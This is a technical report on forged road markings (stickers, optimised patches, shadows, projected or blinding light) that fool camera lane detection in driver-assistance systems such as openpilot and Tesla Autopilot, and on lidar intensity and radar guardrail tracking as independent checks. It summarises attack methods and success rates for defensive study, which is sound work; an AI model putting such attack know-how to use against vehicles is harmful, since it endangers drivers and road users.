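# Lidar, radar, multiple cameras and lead vehicles as checks on camera lane detection against forged road markings

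## How a camera finds the lane, and how a forged marking moves it

A lane-keeping system, also called automated lane centering, is a driver-assistance feature that continuously steers a car to hold it in its lane. It is Level 2 on the car industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers and holds its speed, while the driver must watch the road at all times and take over the moment something goes wrong. Most cars with this feature use a forward-facing camera to find the lane.

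Since 2019, security researchers have shown that stickers, printed patches, shadows and projected light can make a camera lane-detection system report a lane that is not there. In this report, a forged marking is anything of this sort placed on or cast onto the road. A car can gather other evidence about its lane from laser light reflected by the paint, radar tracks of guardrails, images from additional cameras, and the path of the vehicle ahead. How much any of this could help depends on how the car gets from a camera image to a steering command, and on which step the forgery affects.

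### From image to steering

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a study of the security of automated lane centering, divides a typical system into three steps.

The first step is lane detection. Software crops the camera frame to the relevant patch of road, and a neural network (a program trained on many labelled images) picks out points on the lane lines. A curve-fitting routine then draws a smooth line through the points. Many of these networks also use information from earlier frames, because real lane lines hardly change shape in a fraction of a second.

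The second step, lateral control, turns the lines into a steering angle. The controller plots a desired path, usually midway between the left and right lines, and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. In the third step, the car's steering hardware carries out the command, within limits. In the system that Sato and colleagues tested, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25° in each 10-millisecond control step.

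The fitted curve needs a form that a controller can use, and a common one is a cubic polynomial:

y = l0 + l1·x + l2·x² + l3·x³

Here x is the distance ahead of the car and y is how far left the line is at that distance, both in metres. At x = 0 only l0 remains, so l0 is the lateral offset, the sideways distance from the car to the line. The slope at the car is l1, which for small angles is the line's heading relative to the car, in radians. The curvature (one divided by the radius of the bend) is about 2·l2. It changes with distance at a rate of 6·l3, which matters where a straight road eases into a bend.

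For a car centred in a straight lane 3.6 m wide, l0 is 1.8 for the left line and −1.8 for the right line, and the other coefficients are zero. If the road ahead bends left with a radius of 500 m, the curvature is 0.002 and l2 is 0.001, so both lines lie 2.5 m further left 50 m ahead. The system's current values for offset, heading, curvature and the width between the lines make up the lane estimate.

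Some systems no longer separate these steps. openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program from comma.ai that owners can fit to more than 300 car models, now uses one learned model to turn camera images into a planned trajectory (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*). A forged marking then affects the curvature that the model outputs, and there may be no fitted line to inspect. The polynomial is still useful because estimates of the same lane from a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) can all be expressed in that form.

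### Nine-tenths of a metre

A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a lane 3.6 m wide, has (3.6 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.9 m of free road on each side. A check on the camera must be able to detect errors well below 0.9 m to catch one before the wheels reach the line.

Whether and how quickly the car uses up its 0.9 m margin depends on which part of the lane estimate is false. The figures here come from plain geometry and assume that the car follows the false lane exactly. A false offset moves the car sideways only by the size of the error, so an error of 0.4 m leaves it off centre but still in its lane. With a false heading, the error grows as the car drives. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a false lane that diverges from the real one by one degree carries the car sideways at about 0.5 m/s and uses up the margin in about 1.7 seconds. A false curvature can use it up faster. A false bend with a radius of 500 m departs from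 a straight lane by 0.9 m after 30 m of travel, which takes one second.

Sato and colleagues set somewhat tighter margins, 0.735 m on a highway and 0.285 m on a local road, based on typical American lane and vehicle widths. On a 3.6 m lane, the highway margin corresponds to a vehicle about 2.1 m wide. They counted an attack as a success only if the car crossed its margin within 2.5 seconds, a common value for the average driver's reaction time to a road hazard.

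The steering limit gives some protection. By their calculation, one bad frame at 45 mph (72 km/h) can shift the car by no more than 0.3 mm before the next frame arrives, however wrong the detected lane is. A forgery therefore has to keep working over many frames, while the car gets closer to it and is already turning. This makes the attack harder and gives a check many frames in which to detect it.

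### What the experiments did

The forgery in the Dirty Road Patch study resembles the patches that road crews lay over cracks, with stains on top. An optimisation program chose stains that would make the detected lane lines bend to one side, without changing any real lines under the patch. The researchers digitally inserted the patch into images from 80 recorded driving scenarios and computed how the car would move in response. At the least conspicuous of three levels of staining, the attack succeeded in 78 of the 80 scenarios (97.5%), taking 0.903 seconds on average. At the other two levels, it succeeded in all 80, slightly faster. The attack succeeded in at least 90% of cases against each of three versions of openpilot's lane detector with quite different internal designs.

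There is less physical evidence. Sato and colleagues printed a road and a patch on paper at one-twelfth scale and pointed the real camera device at them. The system's steering output was 24.5° to the left, compared with 23.4° predicted by the computer model and 0.9° to the right for the same road without the patch. They then drove a Toyota Camry with openpilot towards cardboard boxes at the side of a dead-end road, feeding false lane output directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false output and in none of the ten without it. The researchers acknowledge that no real car drove over a printed patch. The 97.5% is therefore a rate for edited recordings, and the Camry runs show what a car does once its lane detector has failed.

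The study also assumed free-flowing driving with at least 5 to 9 seconds of clear road ahead, so no lead vehicle (the vehicle directly ahead in the same lane) was close enough to influence the car. This assumption matters for any defence that relies on traffic.

At the same conference, *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reported an attack on a Tesla Model S in auto-steer mode, running Autopilot software from 2018. Jing and colleagues extracted the camera image and the detected lane from the car's computer, searched for small markings that would produce a strong false lane, and put matching stickers on the road. At a crossroads, where the real lines stop for a stretch, the car followed the stickers with nobody touching the wheel and ended 5.1 m to the side, in the lane for oncoming traffic. The deviation is on video, but the reported time of 0.918 seconds at about 40 km/h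 can hardly cover the whole swerve. Moving 5.1 m sideways from a straight course in that time would take a lateral acceleration of about 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide.

The researchers concluded that the detector was too sensitive. It detected faint lines very well, including forged ones. Tesla confirmed that the markings could change the car's behaviour, stressed that drivers must pay attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix.

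Sato and colleagues tested plain white false lines on roads with intact lines, as a comparison for their patch. The false lines succeeded in 2.5% to 53.75% of scenarios, depending on how much road they could use, while the patch succeeded in 66.25% to 100% over the same areas. Intact lines give some protection against crude false ones, but much less against a pattern optimised against the network.

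The newest of the three attacks leaves nothing on the road. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, since revised) used sunlight falling through openings in a canopy to make bright stripes in the canopy's shadow. The stripes misled three recent lane detectors, and in simulation openpilot left its lane in up to 100% of runs in two of the three scenarios. A single false line was not enough, because openpilot fell back on the curb or the real lane geometry as long as it had a true boundary to follow. In the field test, a Honda Civic fitted with a Comma 3X, the comma.ai device that runs openpilot, followed the stripes out of its marked lane and into cardboard barriers.

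That test took place on a controlled private site, and the painted lines were 1.6 m apart, less than half the width of a normal highway lane and too narrow for the Civic to fit between. The test showed that sunlight on real ground took over a real car's steering, which neither of the 2021 papers had shown for a shadow. How far the car would have strayed in a 3.6 m lane is still unknown.

### Defences so far, and the age of the results

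All of these researchers considered defences, but they tested only ones that used the camera's own data, not a second sensor. Sato and colleagues applied five standard ways of cleaning up an image, such as compression and blurring, and found that whenever a filter was mild enough to leave normal driving intact, the patch still succeeded 99 to 100% of the time. In the shadow study, tracking lane lines over time worked better than filtering images. A Kalman filter, which predicts where each lane line should appear next and gives less weight to lines that do not fit the prediction, stopped the system from accepting the false lane in 58.5% to 68.0% of cases, so roughly a third or more still got through.

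Sato and colleagues discuss fusion, which would combine camera lane detection with another source, such as lidar or a high-definition map. Lidar can find lanes by itself because road and paint reflect differently, but in 2021 a unit for automated driving cost at least $4,000, and Level 2 cars generally did without it. A high-definition map, which stores the position of every lane line, seemed more feasible to them, though someone has to survey the roads and keep the map current. They expected false alarms to be the hard part. The car's position on the map is never exact, and lane detectors make mistakes even without an attack, so map and camera will disagree on many roads that have no forged markings. The lidar price is now out of date, but the false-alarm problem remains and applies to every sensor used to check the camera. Jing and colleagues also briefly recommend fusion, with lidar, radar,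 sonar and GPS as candidates, but report no experiment on it.

Chen and colleagues later ran openpilot v0.9.7 in a driving simulator and injected errors of the size that earlier patch studies had reported. They found sideways attacks hard to mitigate, although very alert drivers prevented noticeably more accidents. The experiment assumed that the deception worked, so it does not show that a patch would fool v0.9.7. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier findings that attacks which defeat a single component more than 70% of the time can have no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control. The 2021 percentages are best taken as proof that the weakness exists, not as failure rates for a car bought in 2026.

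### Four kinds of forgery

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts earlier attacks on lane detection into objects placed on the road and patterns induced on it, such as shadows. A slightly finer division, by what physically changes, works better for judging other sensors as checks on the camera.

| Kind | What changes | Example |
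|---|---|---|
| Real paint or tape | There is new material on the road that looks like a line | The stickers of Jing and colleagues |
| Printed patch | There is a new surface, with a pattern that misleads the network and need not look like a line to a person | The stained patch of Sato and colleagues |
| Light or shadow on the road | Only the brightness changes; the surface is the same as before | The canopy; a projector on a drone |
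| Light aimed at the lens | Nothing on the road changes, only the image | A strong beam that blinds the camera |

The drone in the third row comes from a team led by Ben Nassi. According to the trade magazine Power Systems Design, the drone projected lane markers onto the road that guided Tesla's Autopilot into the opposite lane. Jing and colleagues say that such projections, unlike stickers, work only in the dark and are easy for a driver to notice.

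The fourth kind of attack blinds the camera. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras (the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge"), describes beams strong enough to saturate the image sensor, which makes the camera lose the true lines without gaining a false one. This is not strictly a forged marking, but it is included here because it needs a different defence. A washed-out image can trigger an alarm by itself, and the car then needs a replacement for the camera, whereas a clean false lane triggers no alarm, and the car needs something that contradicts it.

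### When a second opinion counts

Lane departure warning, a function that alerts the driver when the car is about to cross a line, was running during the attack on the Camry that hit the boxes. It gave no alert because it took its lines from the same detector that the attack had corrupted. According to those lines, the car was in the middle of its lane.

Suppose a second source of lane evidence is wrong on 1% of all roads. A forgery that fools the camera will also get past the second source 1% of the time only if the second source's errors are unrelated to the forgery. The relevant figure is the probability that the second source is wrong *given that the forgery has already fooled the camera*. For a warning function that uses the same detector, that probability is close to one, however rarely the function is wrong on ordinary roads.

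Independent evidence is evidence that the same forgery would not corrupt in the same way at the same time. A radar that loses track of a guardrail for a second is wrong in a different way from the camera, because it does not shift the lane by the same amount and in the same direction as the forged marking. The two sources still disagree, and that disagreement is the useful signal. A network that combines several sensors has to pass the same test, because having more than one input does not guarantee independent evidence.

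Independence is not enough either. The Camry's collision warning and automatic emergency braking were Toyota's own, separate from openpilot. The warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the brakes never came on. These functions detect obstacles but not the lane, so they could respond only when the car had nearly reached the boxes. A useful check has to provide evidence about the lane itself while some of the 0.9 m is left.

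At Level 2, the driver is supposed to be the independent check. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people pictures of the road ahead and asked them to imagine that the car was steering itself. Even with the most conspicuous patch, fewer than 25% said they would take over before the patch began to affect the car. In the shadow study, 83.6% of participants did not notice the false stripes in simulated driving videos. People see these forgeries but take them for dirt or sunlight, an assumption that is correct on nearly every road they drive.

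Whether a sensor is an independent check on the camera also depends on the kind of forgery. A shadow changes only how much sunlight the road reflects, so a sensor that emits its own light, such as lidar, has a fair chance of correctly detecting no line. Fresh road paint in the wrong place is real paint, so the same sensor may well detect a line there, as the camera does.

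## Lidar intensity: what laser light shows about road paint

A lidar sends out short pulses of infrared laser light and calculates the distance to whatever each pulse hits from the time the light takes to return. With each point's position, the sensor also reports lidar intensity, the strength of the returned light. The positions reveal curbs and guardrails, but paint shows up mainly in the intensity, because even a raised marking stands only about 4 mm above the road and car lidars measure distance to within 2 or 3 cm.

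### Why paint returns more light than asphalt

Crews drop glass beads onto wet road paint so that a driver's own headlights light up the line at night. Light enters a bead, reflects off the paint behind it and leaves in roughly the direction it came from, which makes the line retroreflective. The beads work equally well for a lidar, because its detector sits right beside its laser. Asphalt scatters light in all directions, so little of it goes back to the car.

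*Analysis and Radiometric Calibration for Backscatter Intensity of Hyperspectral LiDAR* gives the equation for the returned power:

Pr = Pt · D² · σ · ηatm · ηsys / (4π · R⁴ · β²)

Pt is the power sent out, Pr the power received, R the range, D the diameter of the receiving lens and β the angle at which the beam spreads. The two η terms stand for losses in the air and in the instrument. The target enters through σ, its backscatter cross-section:

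σ = 4π · ρ · A · cos θ / Ω

Here ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects, A is the area of the laser spot, θ is the angle of incidence (between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface), and Ω is the cone of directions into which the light scatters. The spot grows with distance, so A = πR²β²/4. A matte surface scatters evenly, which makes Ω equal to π. Putting both into the first equation cancels β and two of the four powers of R:

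Pr = Pt · D² · ρ · cos θ · ηatm · ηsys / (4R²)

On a flat road the angle matters as much as the range. For a lidar at height h, cos θ is h/R, so the return from bare asphalt falls with the cube of the distance. With the sensor on the roof, 1.8 m up, asphalt 50 m ahead returns about 120 times less light than asphalt 10 m ahead. Beads lose much less light to the angle because they send light back to its source even when it arrives at a shallow angle, so a line far from the car stands out mainly because of its beads.

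Road authorities already measure the retroreflectivity of markings, which is their brightness per unit of light falling on them, in millicandela per square metre per lux. The instrument they use, a retroreflectometer, simulates a driver's view by headlight. *Leveraging LiDAR Intensity to Evaluate Roadway Pavement Markings* (2021) compared retroreflectivity with lidar intensity along 70 miles of highway in Indiana, using a lidar vehicle followed by a car carrying a retroreflectometer. On the part of the route with a clean road surface, retroreflectivity explained 87% of the variation in lidar intensity for the right edge line and 63% for the broken centre line.

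The choice of bead makes a large difference to lidar intensity. *Effect of road marking materials on LiDAR response* (2023) compared standard lines on one side of a lane with premium-bead lines on the other, using a 128-beam lidar driven between them 25 times on a dry, closed course in Austria. The premium line had a retroreflectivity of 749, against 201 for the standard one, and its median intensity was 56% higher. The gap widened with distance, from 53% within 15 m of the car to 98% between 30 and 45 m. Over the same distances, the standard line lost 36% of its median intensity and the premium line 13%. Three members of the team work for a company that makes road markings, and the test used only three stripes on each side. The direction of the result agrees with the physics, but the percentages come from one sensor, whose software reports values on a reflectivity scale rather than the raw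 strength of the echo.

### From a cloud of points to a line

To extract lane markings, software first finds the road surface by discarding points that are too high or too far to the side. Eckelmann, Trautmann and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Evaluation of a Novel Lane Marking Type*, found the surface with RANSAC, which repeatedly fits a plane to small random samples of points and keeps the plane that fits the most points.

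Next comes the correction of the intensities, since a patch of asphalt near the car can return more light than a line far away. *A Review of LIDAR Radiometric Processing* gives the textbook correction, which simply reverses the equation:

Ic = I · (R² / Rref²) · (1 / cos α)

I is the raw value, Rref a reference range chosen by the user and α the angle of incidence. With a reference range of 10 m, the correction multiplies the reading from a piece of road 30 m ahead by about 150. That factor is right for asphalt but too large for a beaded line, which loses less light. The correction also amplifies noise by the same factor.

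The alternative is to correct the intensity readings using the scan data itself, without a physical model or reference target. In *LiDAR-based Lane Marking Extraction through Intensity Thresholding and Deep Learning Approaches*, Cheng, Patel and colleagues (2020) assumed that a spot of road should give the same value whichever laser beam hits it. They divided a stretch of road into small cells. For each beam and each raw value, they found the cells where that beam had recorded that value, averaged the other beams' readings there, and used the average as the corrected reading.

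*Generalized LiDAR Intensity Normalization and Its Positive Impact* (Cheng, Lin and Habib, 2022) extends the idea to several sensors at once, and its raw readings show why this is necessary. The numbers are mean intensities on each sensor's own scale.

| Lidar | Asphalt | Line on asphalt | Concrete | Line on concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegl VUX-1HA | 105 | 160 | 129 | 158 |
| Z+F Profiler 9012 | 48 | 231 | 54 | 234 |
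| Velodyne HDL-32E | 11 | 69 | 21 | 58 |
| Velodyne VLP-16 Hi-Res | 5 | 56 | 6 | 46 |

An intensity of 58 corresponds to a painted line on one of these sensors and is close to the value for bare asphalt on another. After normalisation, pavement measured between 71 and 79 on all four sensors, and lines between 84 and 92. Concrete is paler than asphalt, so lines contrast less with it on most of the sensors. On the HDL-32E, a line is about six times as bright as asphalt but less than three times as bright as concrete.

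With corrected intensities, the simplest way to find paint is to apply a threshold. The Indiana researchers kept the brightest 5% of points in each block of road. They then removed runs of bright points too wide to be a line, grouped the rest by density, discarded groups that were not long and straight, and joined the pieces that lined up. A percentile threshold selects points even from a block with no paint, so the clean-up stages have to determine when there is no line, which is the result most needed when checking for a forged marking.

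A neural network can replace the intensity threshold. Both methods are usually judged by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported lines that were real) with recall (the share of real lines that were found); 100% is perfect. Cheng, Patel and colleagues found that thresholding the raw intensities scored only 65.1% on concrete, while a network trained on automatically generated labels scored about 85% on both surfaces. But networks depend more on the sensor that produced their training data. When Cheng, Lin and Habib trained one on raw intensities from one survey vehicle and ran it on data from another with different lidars, it scored below 1%. Normalising the intensities raised the score to 86.2% when the training data came from the vehicle with the higher-resolution lidars, but only to 5.3% when it came from the other vehicle. A carmaker that changes its lidar supplier will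 therefore probably need to retrain its network.

The last step fits a curve through the bright points. Eckelmann and colleagues used a second-degree polynomial, which gives an offset, a heading and a curvature, the same quantities as in the camera's lane estimate.

Much of this work comes from road surveying, where the software doesn't have to run in real time. Cheng, Lin and Habib's geometric method took about 450 seconds to process each mile of road, and their neural network took about 25. A car at 55 mph covers a mile in about 65 seconds.

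### Networks that find lanes from lidar alone

Lane detection research for driving uses single lidar scans or short series of them, viewed from above. *K-Lane* (2021) introduced the first large open dataset of lidar scans with labelled lanes, with more than 15,000 frames from Korean roads, and a network to detect the lanes. *Pandar128 dataset for lane line detection* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) reports that this network scores 82.1% on the K-Lane data. A follow-up, *Row-wise LiDAR Lane Detection Network with Lane Correlation Refinement* (2022), used the same data but searched for lanes row by row instead of classifying every pixel.

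Both designs did worse in later tests. In two comparisons in *Advancements in 3D Lane Detection Using LiDAR Point Clouds* (2023), the K-Lane network scored 72.2% and 68.7%, the row-wise one 69.5% and 65.1%, and the paper's own network, LiLaDet, 74.2% and 72.4%. Seen from above, LiLaDet's lines were on average about 15 cm from the true ones. That is small compared with the 0.9 m a car has on each side, so when these networks find the right line, they place it accurately enough to contradict a camera.

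To make the K-Lane labels, the researchers thresholded the lidar intensity, took the bright points as candidates and drew the lanes through them. A line too worn to return much light is unlikely to be labelled, so the score is a better measure of performance on lines that the lidar registered than on all the lines on the road.

Beránek and colleagues recorded 29 one-minute drives in Germany with a 128-beam lidar, 24 of them on highways and 5 in rain. Their baseline method divides the road into 5 cm squares, uses a network to label each square as white line, yellow line or background, then groups the squares and fits lines through them. A point counts as correct if it lies within 20 cm of the true line. F1 averaged 0.849 over six test drives and ranged from 0.594 to 0.926. (The text of the paper has 80.95%, which matches the average of a different, grid-based score in the same results.) The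 method traced lines up to 25 m ahead in bad weather and up to 40 m otherwise. The test area ended at 40 m, so the reach in good weather may be longer.

*Super LiDAR Intensity for Robotic Perception* (2025) used a network to fill in the sparse intensity image from a low-cost lidar, then ran a standard camera lane detector on the result. Performance was stable in three kinds of lighting. In *Cyclops* (2026), Gao, Shu and colleagues built on that method and compared it with a camera. They trained one copy of a lane detector on camera images, one on filled-in intensity images and one on intensity images that a second network had turned into artificial colour photographs.

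| Input | Accuracy in bright light | Accuracy in near-darkness | Reported lanes that were false, bright / near-dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 96.5% | 71.2% | 3.1% / 16.3% |
| Lidar intensity | 96.1% | 93.3% | 5.2% / 6.9% |
| Lidar intensity, colourised | 95.8% | 95.2% | 3.8% / 4.2% |

The test set was 200 images from a ground robot moving at walking pace, so the figures don't measure performance on motorways. They still show that lidar intensity alone contains nearly as much lane information as a daylight photograph and hardly depends on daylight.

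The plain intensity image is a safer check on a camera than the colourised one, even though the colourised one scores slightly better. The colouring network learned from ordinary photographs what roads tend to look like, and Gao and colleagues report that it sometimes produces false structures far from the sensor. A check should avoid a step that adds plausible detail. Colourising also takes about 0.24 seconds a frame, on top of 0.05 for filling in the gaps, and a car at 30 m/s travels nearly 9 m during the two steps.

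The false-lane column shows the false-alarm problem that Sato and colleagues expected from any second source. If 5% of the lanes a lidar reports are false and it scans ten times a second, it would report a false lane at least every two seconds if the errors were spread evenly. A usable check therefore has to wait until a disagreement persists over several scans. The car's steering limits leave time for that because they slow the effect of a forgery.

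### How much of a line is left at 50 m

Lidar resolution sets a limit that no network can remove. If a lidar is 1.8 m above the road, with 0.1° (0.00175 rad) between neighbouring points in a scan line and 0.2° between scan lines, its points at 50 m lie about 9 cm apart across the road (50 × 0.00175 = 0.087 m). The beam that meets the road at 50 m points 2.06° below the horizontal. The next beam up points 1.86° below the horizontal and meets the road at 1.8 / tan 1.86° = 55.4 m, more than 5 m further on.

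| Distance ahead | Gap between points across the road | Gap to the next scan line | Points on a 10 cm line | Points on a 15 cm line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.7 cm | 0.2 m | 5–6 | 8–9 |
| 20 m | 3.5 cm | 0.8 m | 2–3 | 4–5 |
| 30 m | 5.2 cm | 1.9 m | 1–2 | 2–3 |
| 50 m | 8.7 cm | 5.4 m | 1–2 | 1–2 |

At 50 m, a solid line appears as one or two bright points about every 5 m. The stripes in the Austrian test were 6 m long with 12 m between them, so about one scan line would cross each stripe at that distance. The points on a line still locate it to within roughly 10 cm, but they don't show its pattern, so a single bright point could equally be a reflective stud or a piece of debris.

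The beam of the Austrian lidar spread by 1.5 milliradians horizontally and 3.6 vertically. At 50 m the spot is about 8 cm wide, which fits on a line, but the shallow angle stretches it along some 5 m of road, and the sensor reports a single distance for all of it.

At 30 m/s and 20 scans a second, the car moves 1.5 m between scans, so combining four scans in a row fills in the 5.4 m gap in about 0.15 seconds. Lining up the points requires precise data on the car's motion, which is why Beránek and colleagues supply it with their scans.

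The near range matters most for catching a forgery. The false bend of 500 m radius that uses up a car's margin within 30 m is already 0.4 m off a straight road at 20 m, and 1.6 m off at 40 m. At 20 to 30 m the lidar still puts several scan lines with a few points each on every marking, and a disagreement of half a metre is several times its error. A good lidar on a dry road with fresh paint should therefore be able to show that such a bend is false as soon as the camera detects it. In bad weather, with a reach of 25 m, the lidar could find a disagreement of at most about 0.6 m, and a car at motorway speed covers that 25 m in 0.8 seconds.

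### Worn paint, sealed cracks, rain and snow

Tyres and snowploughs wear away the beads along with the paint, and intensity falls from year to year. Eckelmann and colleagues cite an earlier extraction method that found the markings on 80 of 93 test roads and missed the rest because of wear and erosion. Cameras also struggle with worn lines, so lidar may help least on the roads where the camera's estimate is weakest.

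Crews seal cracks with dark strips of bitumen, which a camera can mistake for lane lines. Lidar detection that selects the brightest points is unlikely to pick up dark sealant. But sealant often runs along the paint or over it, and on the heavily sealed part of the Indiana route it partly covered the lines. Including that part lowered the share of variation in intensity that retroreflectivity explained from 87% to 75% for the edge line and from 63% to 50% for the centre line.

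Water does more harm, because a film over the beads disrupts how they return light, and a wet, smooth surface reflects the beam forwards, away from the car. On a fully wet road, a line can become indistinguishable from the pavement in intensity, even with beads made for wet conditions, while people still see it clearly. Raindrops and fog also scatter and absorb part of the pulse. Snow on the road covers the paint, blocking both laser light and sunlight. *Effect of road marking materials on LiDAR response* covered only dry roads and lists rain and snow among the conditions that still need testing. It cites earlier work that found that reliable detection requires raised markings, which drain water.

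In all these conditions, a missing line in the lidar data is weak evidence of forgery. A system that treated every missing line as proof of forgery would raise an alarm whenever it rained heavily. It would be much safer to act only when the lidar detects lines in a different place from the camera.

### What a lidar would record of each forgery

None of these experiments tested a lidar on a forged marking. Predictions of how a lidar would respond to each of the four kinds of forgery come partly from tests of something similar and partly from physics.

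The closest test to a forgery in real paint or tape is by Eckelmann and colleagues, who stuck commercial retroreflective marking tape along the outer edge of a test track and drove around the track with a 64-beam lidar. The tape's retroreflectivity was 352, against 50 for the track's ordinary lines. The lidar detected the tape up to 31 m ahead and failed in 7.9% of frames, while the camera detected it up to 16 m ahead and failed in 22.7%. A failure meant detecting no line, or one more than 1.5 m from the true position, which is too generous a limit for judging a check that must work within 0.9 m. The tape in this test was a legitimate marking in its proper place. The same tape in the wrong place would give the same return, and the lidar would confirm the false lane.

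*Detection of Building Equipment from Mobile Laser Scanning Point Clouds* notes that painted surfaces generally return a strong signal and asphalt a weak one. A plain white strip without beads should therefore stand out near the car. Further away, the gap between the strip and the asphalt should be much smaller, because the strip's return falls with the cosine of the angle of incidence, while a beaded line's mostly does not. Nobody appears to have tested whether this difference in falloff is large enough to tell a sticker from a road line, and old road lines with few beads left would look much the same as a sticker.

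If the true lines are still there, the lidar detects both them and the forged ones, and the car at least has two conflicting sets of lines to resolve. At the crossroads where Jing and colleagues placed their stickers, the real lines stopped, so a lidar would have detected only the stickers.

A printed patch is thinner than the lidar's distance error, so the measured positions would not reveal it. The intensity of its return depends on how the ink and the sheet reflect near-infrared light, and two inks that look equally black can differ widely at a lidar's wavelength. *4D Pointwise Terrestrial Laser Scanning Calibration* found that the return from a coloured target depends on its colour as well as on range and angle, so a printed pattern could well leave some trace. That work used a stationary survey scanner and coloured targets, not prints on a road. The lidar studies of lanes measured paint,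 tape, asphalt and concrete, and Sato and colleagues tested their patch only with cameras, so none of these studies measured how such a patch reflects near-infrared light.

Even so, a lidar network would probably keep detecting the real lines, perhaps with some extra noise where the patch lies. Sato and colleagues optimised the stains against a network that reads camera images, not against a lidar network, whose input is a view from above built from points several centimetres apart. This prediction is based on how the attack was made, and a measurement could overturn it.

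Light or shadow on the road should not look like paint to a lidar, because the lidar supplies its own light. Sunlight contains infrared, which adds background noise to the detector, so a sunlit stripe may be slightly noisier than the shade around it, but it should not look brighter in the way paint does. The physics is well understood, though the evidence from tests is indirect. Gao and colleagues found that lane detection from intensity changed by less than three percentage points between bright light and near-darkness, but they did not test shadows shaped like lines. Repeating the canopy attack with a roof-mounted lidar would be an inexpensive experiment. If the physics holds, the lidar would detect the two painted lines and nothing where the bright stripes were.

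Visible light aimed at a camera's lens and strong enough to saturate it should leave a lidar mostly unaffected, because a lidar admits only a narrow band of wavelengths around that of its laser. *Effect of road marking materials on LiDAR response* refers to earlier tests in which glare meant the camera could not see the markings at all, while lidar kept working. When the camera is blinded, the lidar has to supply the whole lane estimate until the driver takes over, with the reach and reliability described above.

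### False returns from an attacker

A lidar's detector registers any pulse of the right wavelength that arrives while it is waiting for an echo. For about a decade, security researchers have exploited this by firing their own laser pulses at commercial sensors. Some of these attacks add false points, and others drown out real echoes so that points disappear. Most have targeted obstacle detection, for example by creating a phantom car ahead or making a real one vanish from the data. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature, which makes false points harder to place. Preventing attackers from removing real points is more difficult.

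Attackers are unlikely to forge a lane by adding points to a lidar scan, because a false lane line would be harder to create than a phantom car. The points would have to lie exactly in the plane of the road, in a strip 10 or 15 cm wide, with the intensity of paint, and stay in the same place on the ground from scan to scan as the car moves. To defeat a cross-check, they would also have to match whatever the camera was being shown at that moment.

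Suppressing the road echoes is the more realistic worry, because if the camera detects a forged marking, the car would have no lidar data to check it against. However, a lidar that loses the road surface as well as the paint on a dry day is either faulty or under attack, and in either case the car can hand control back to the driver.

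## Guardrails, barriers and curbs as limits on where the lane can be

Reflective tape in the wrong place looks much like any other road line in lidar data. But tape, printed patches, shadows and strong lights aimed at the camera do not move the guardrail beside the road. A road edge, meaning a physical limit such as a guardrail, barrier or curb, is therefore independent evidence against all four kinds of forgery. The forward radar that many cars already use to keep a set distance from the car ahead can also detect guardrails, because it picks up echoes from the roadside.

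### Why radar misses ordinary paint

A car radar sends out radio waves at about 77 GHz, which have a wavelength of 3.9 mm. It measures a reflecting object's distance, its bearing (the horizontal angle from straight ahead) and how fast the distance is changing. The strength of the echo depends on the object's radar cross-section, which is an area. For a large metal sphere, it equals the area of the sphere's circular outline.

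Feng (2019), in *Lane and Road Marking Detection with a High Resolution Automotive Radar*, calculated that an object lying on the road 30 m ahead needs a radar cross-section of about 0.03 m² to be detected by a prototype radar mounted 15 cm above the road. Painted lines return too little power, and their colour makes no difference to a radar. At that height and distance the beam meets the road at only 0.3°, so most of the power that hits a flat line continues forwards.

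The glass beads that make a line bright for lidar are too small to make it visible to radar. Based on Feng's figures, metal balls 0.2 mm across, packed over a strip 2 m long and 15 cm wide, would have a combined radar cross-section of at most 0.001 m², and glass beads of the same size would return less.

Feng therefore tried building reflectors into the line, and low metal corner reflectors worked best. Samples 1 mm high were detectable up to 13 m away, 5 mm samples up to 33 m and 10 mm samples up to 42 m. The rules Feng cites allow raised ribs of 8 to 11 mm on motorways and 5 to 8 mm on other roads, so useful heights are within the limits. A coat of white paint, which keeps the line visible to cameras, reduced the returned power by a little under half.

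Dirt and water had a much larger effect. A sponge holding 20 g of water over the corner of the reflector cut the echo about 200-fold and the range from 29 m to 16 m, and 50 g of gravel reduced the range by a similar amount. Feng proposed tilting the reflector by a degree or two to drain the water, but had no remedy for gravel or leaves. The tests used handmade foil-on-foam samples on test tracks. Until road authorities install such markings, radar has to rely on roadside objects to locate the lane.

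### From echoes to a curve

Radar software first separates stationary objects from traffic. If the car travels at speed v, the distance to a stationary object at bearing β shrinks at v · cos β. When v is 30 m/s, a guardrail post 10° to one side closes at 29.5 m/s, while a car ahead doing 25 m/s closes at 5 m/s. The software keeps the echoes whose closing speed fits the formula. It can take v from the car's own speed signal or estimate it from the radar data. Feng estimated it from echoes off the road surface and got 4.65 m/s when the true speed was 4.46 m/s.

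This filter lets parked cars and stationary queues through. Closing speed is also ambiguous for radars that face sideways, because it is zero both for a wall directly beside the car (cos 90° is zero) and for a lorry driving alongside at the same speed.

Next, the software groups the remaining echoes. Feng found that guardrail echoes come mainly from the posts, which makes them sparse and regular, while curbstones and grass return a denser scatter. Wu and Noh (2025), in *Road Boundary Detection Using 4D mmWave Radar for Autonomous Driving*, used a newer type of radar that also measures height. They label each point as road edge or not, then rescale the distances along the direction of travel, because road edges usually run that way. Finally, they group the edge points with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points with enough close neighbours and leaves out isolated ones.

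The third step fits a curve to each group. Wu and Noh use Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that gives a 95% confidence band along with the curve. The band would be useful for checking a camera because it shows how far the camera must disagree with the curve for the difference to be meaningful.

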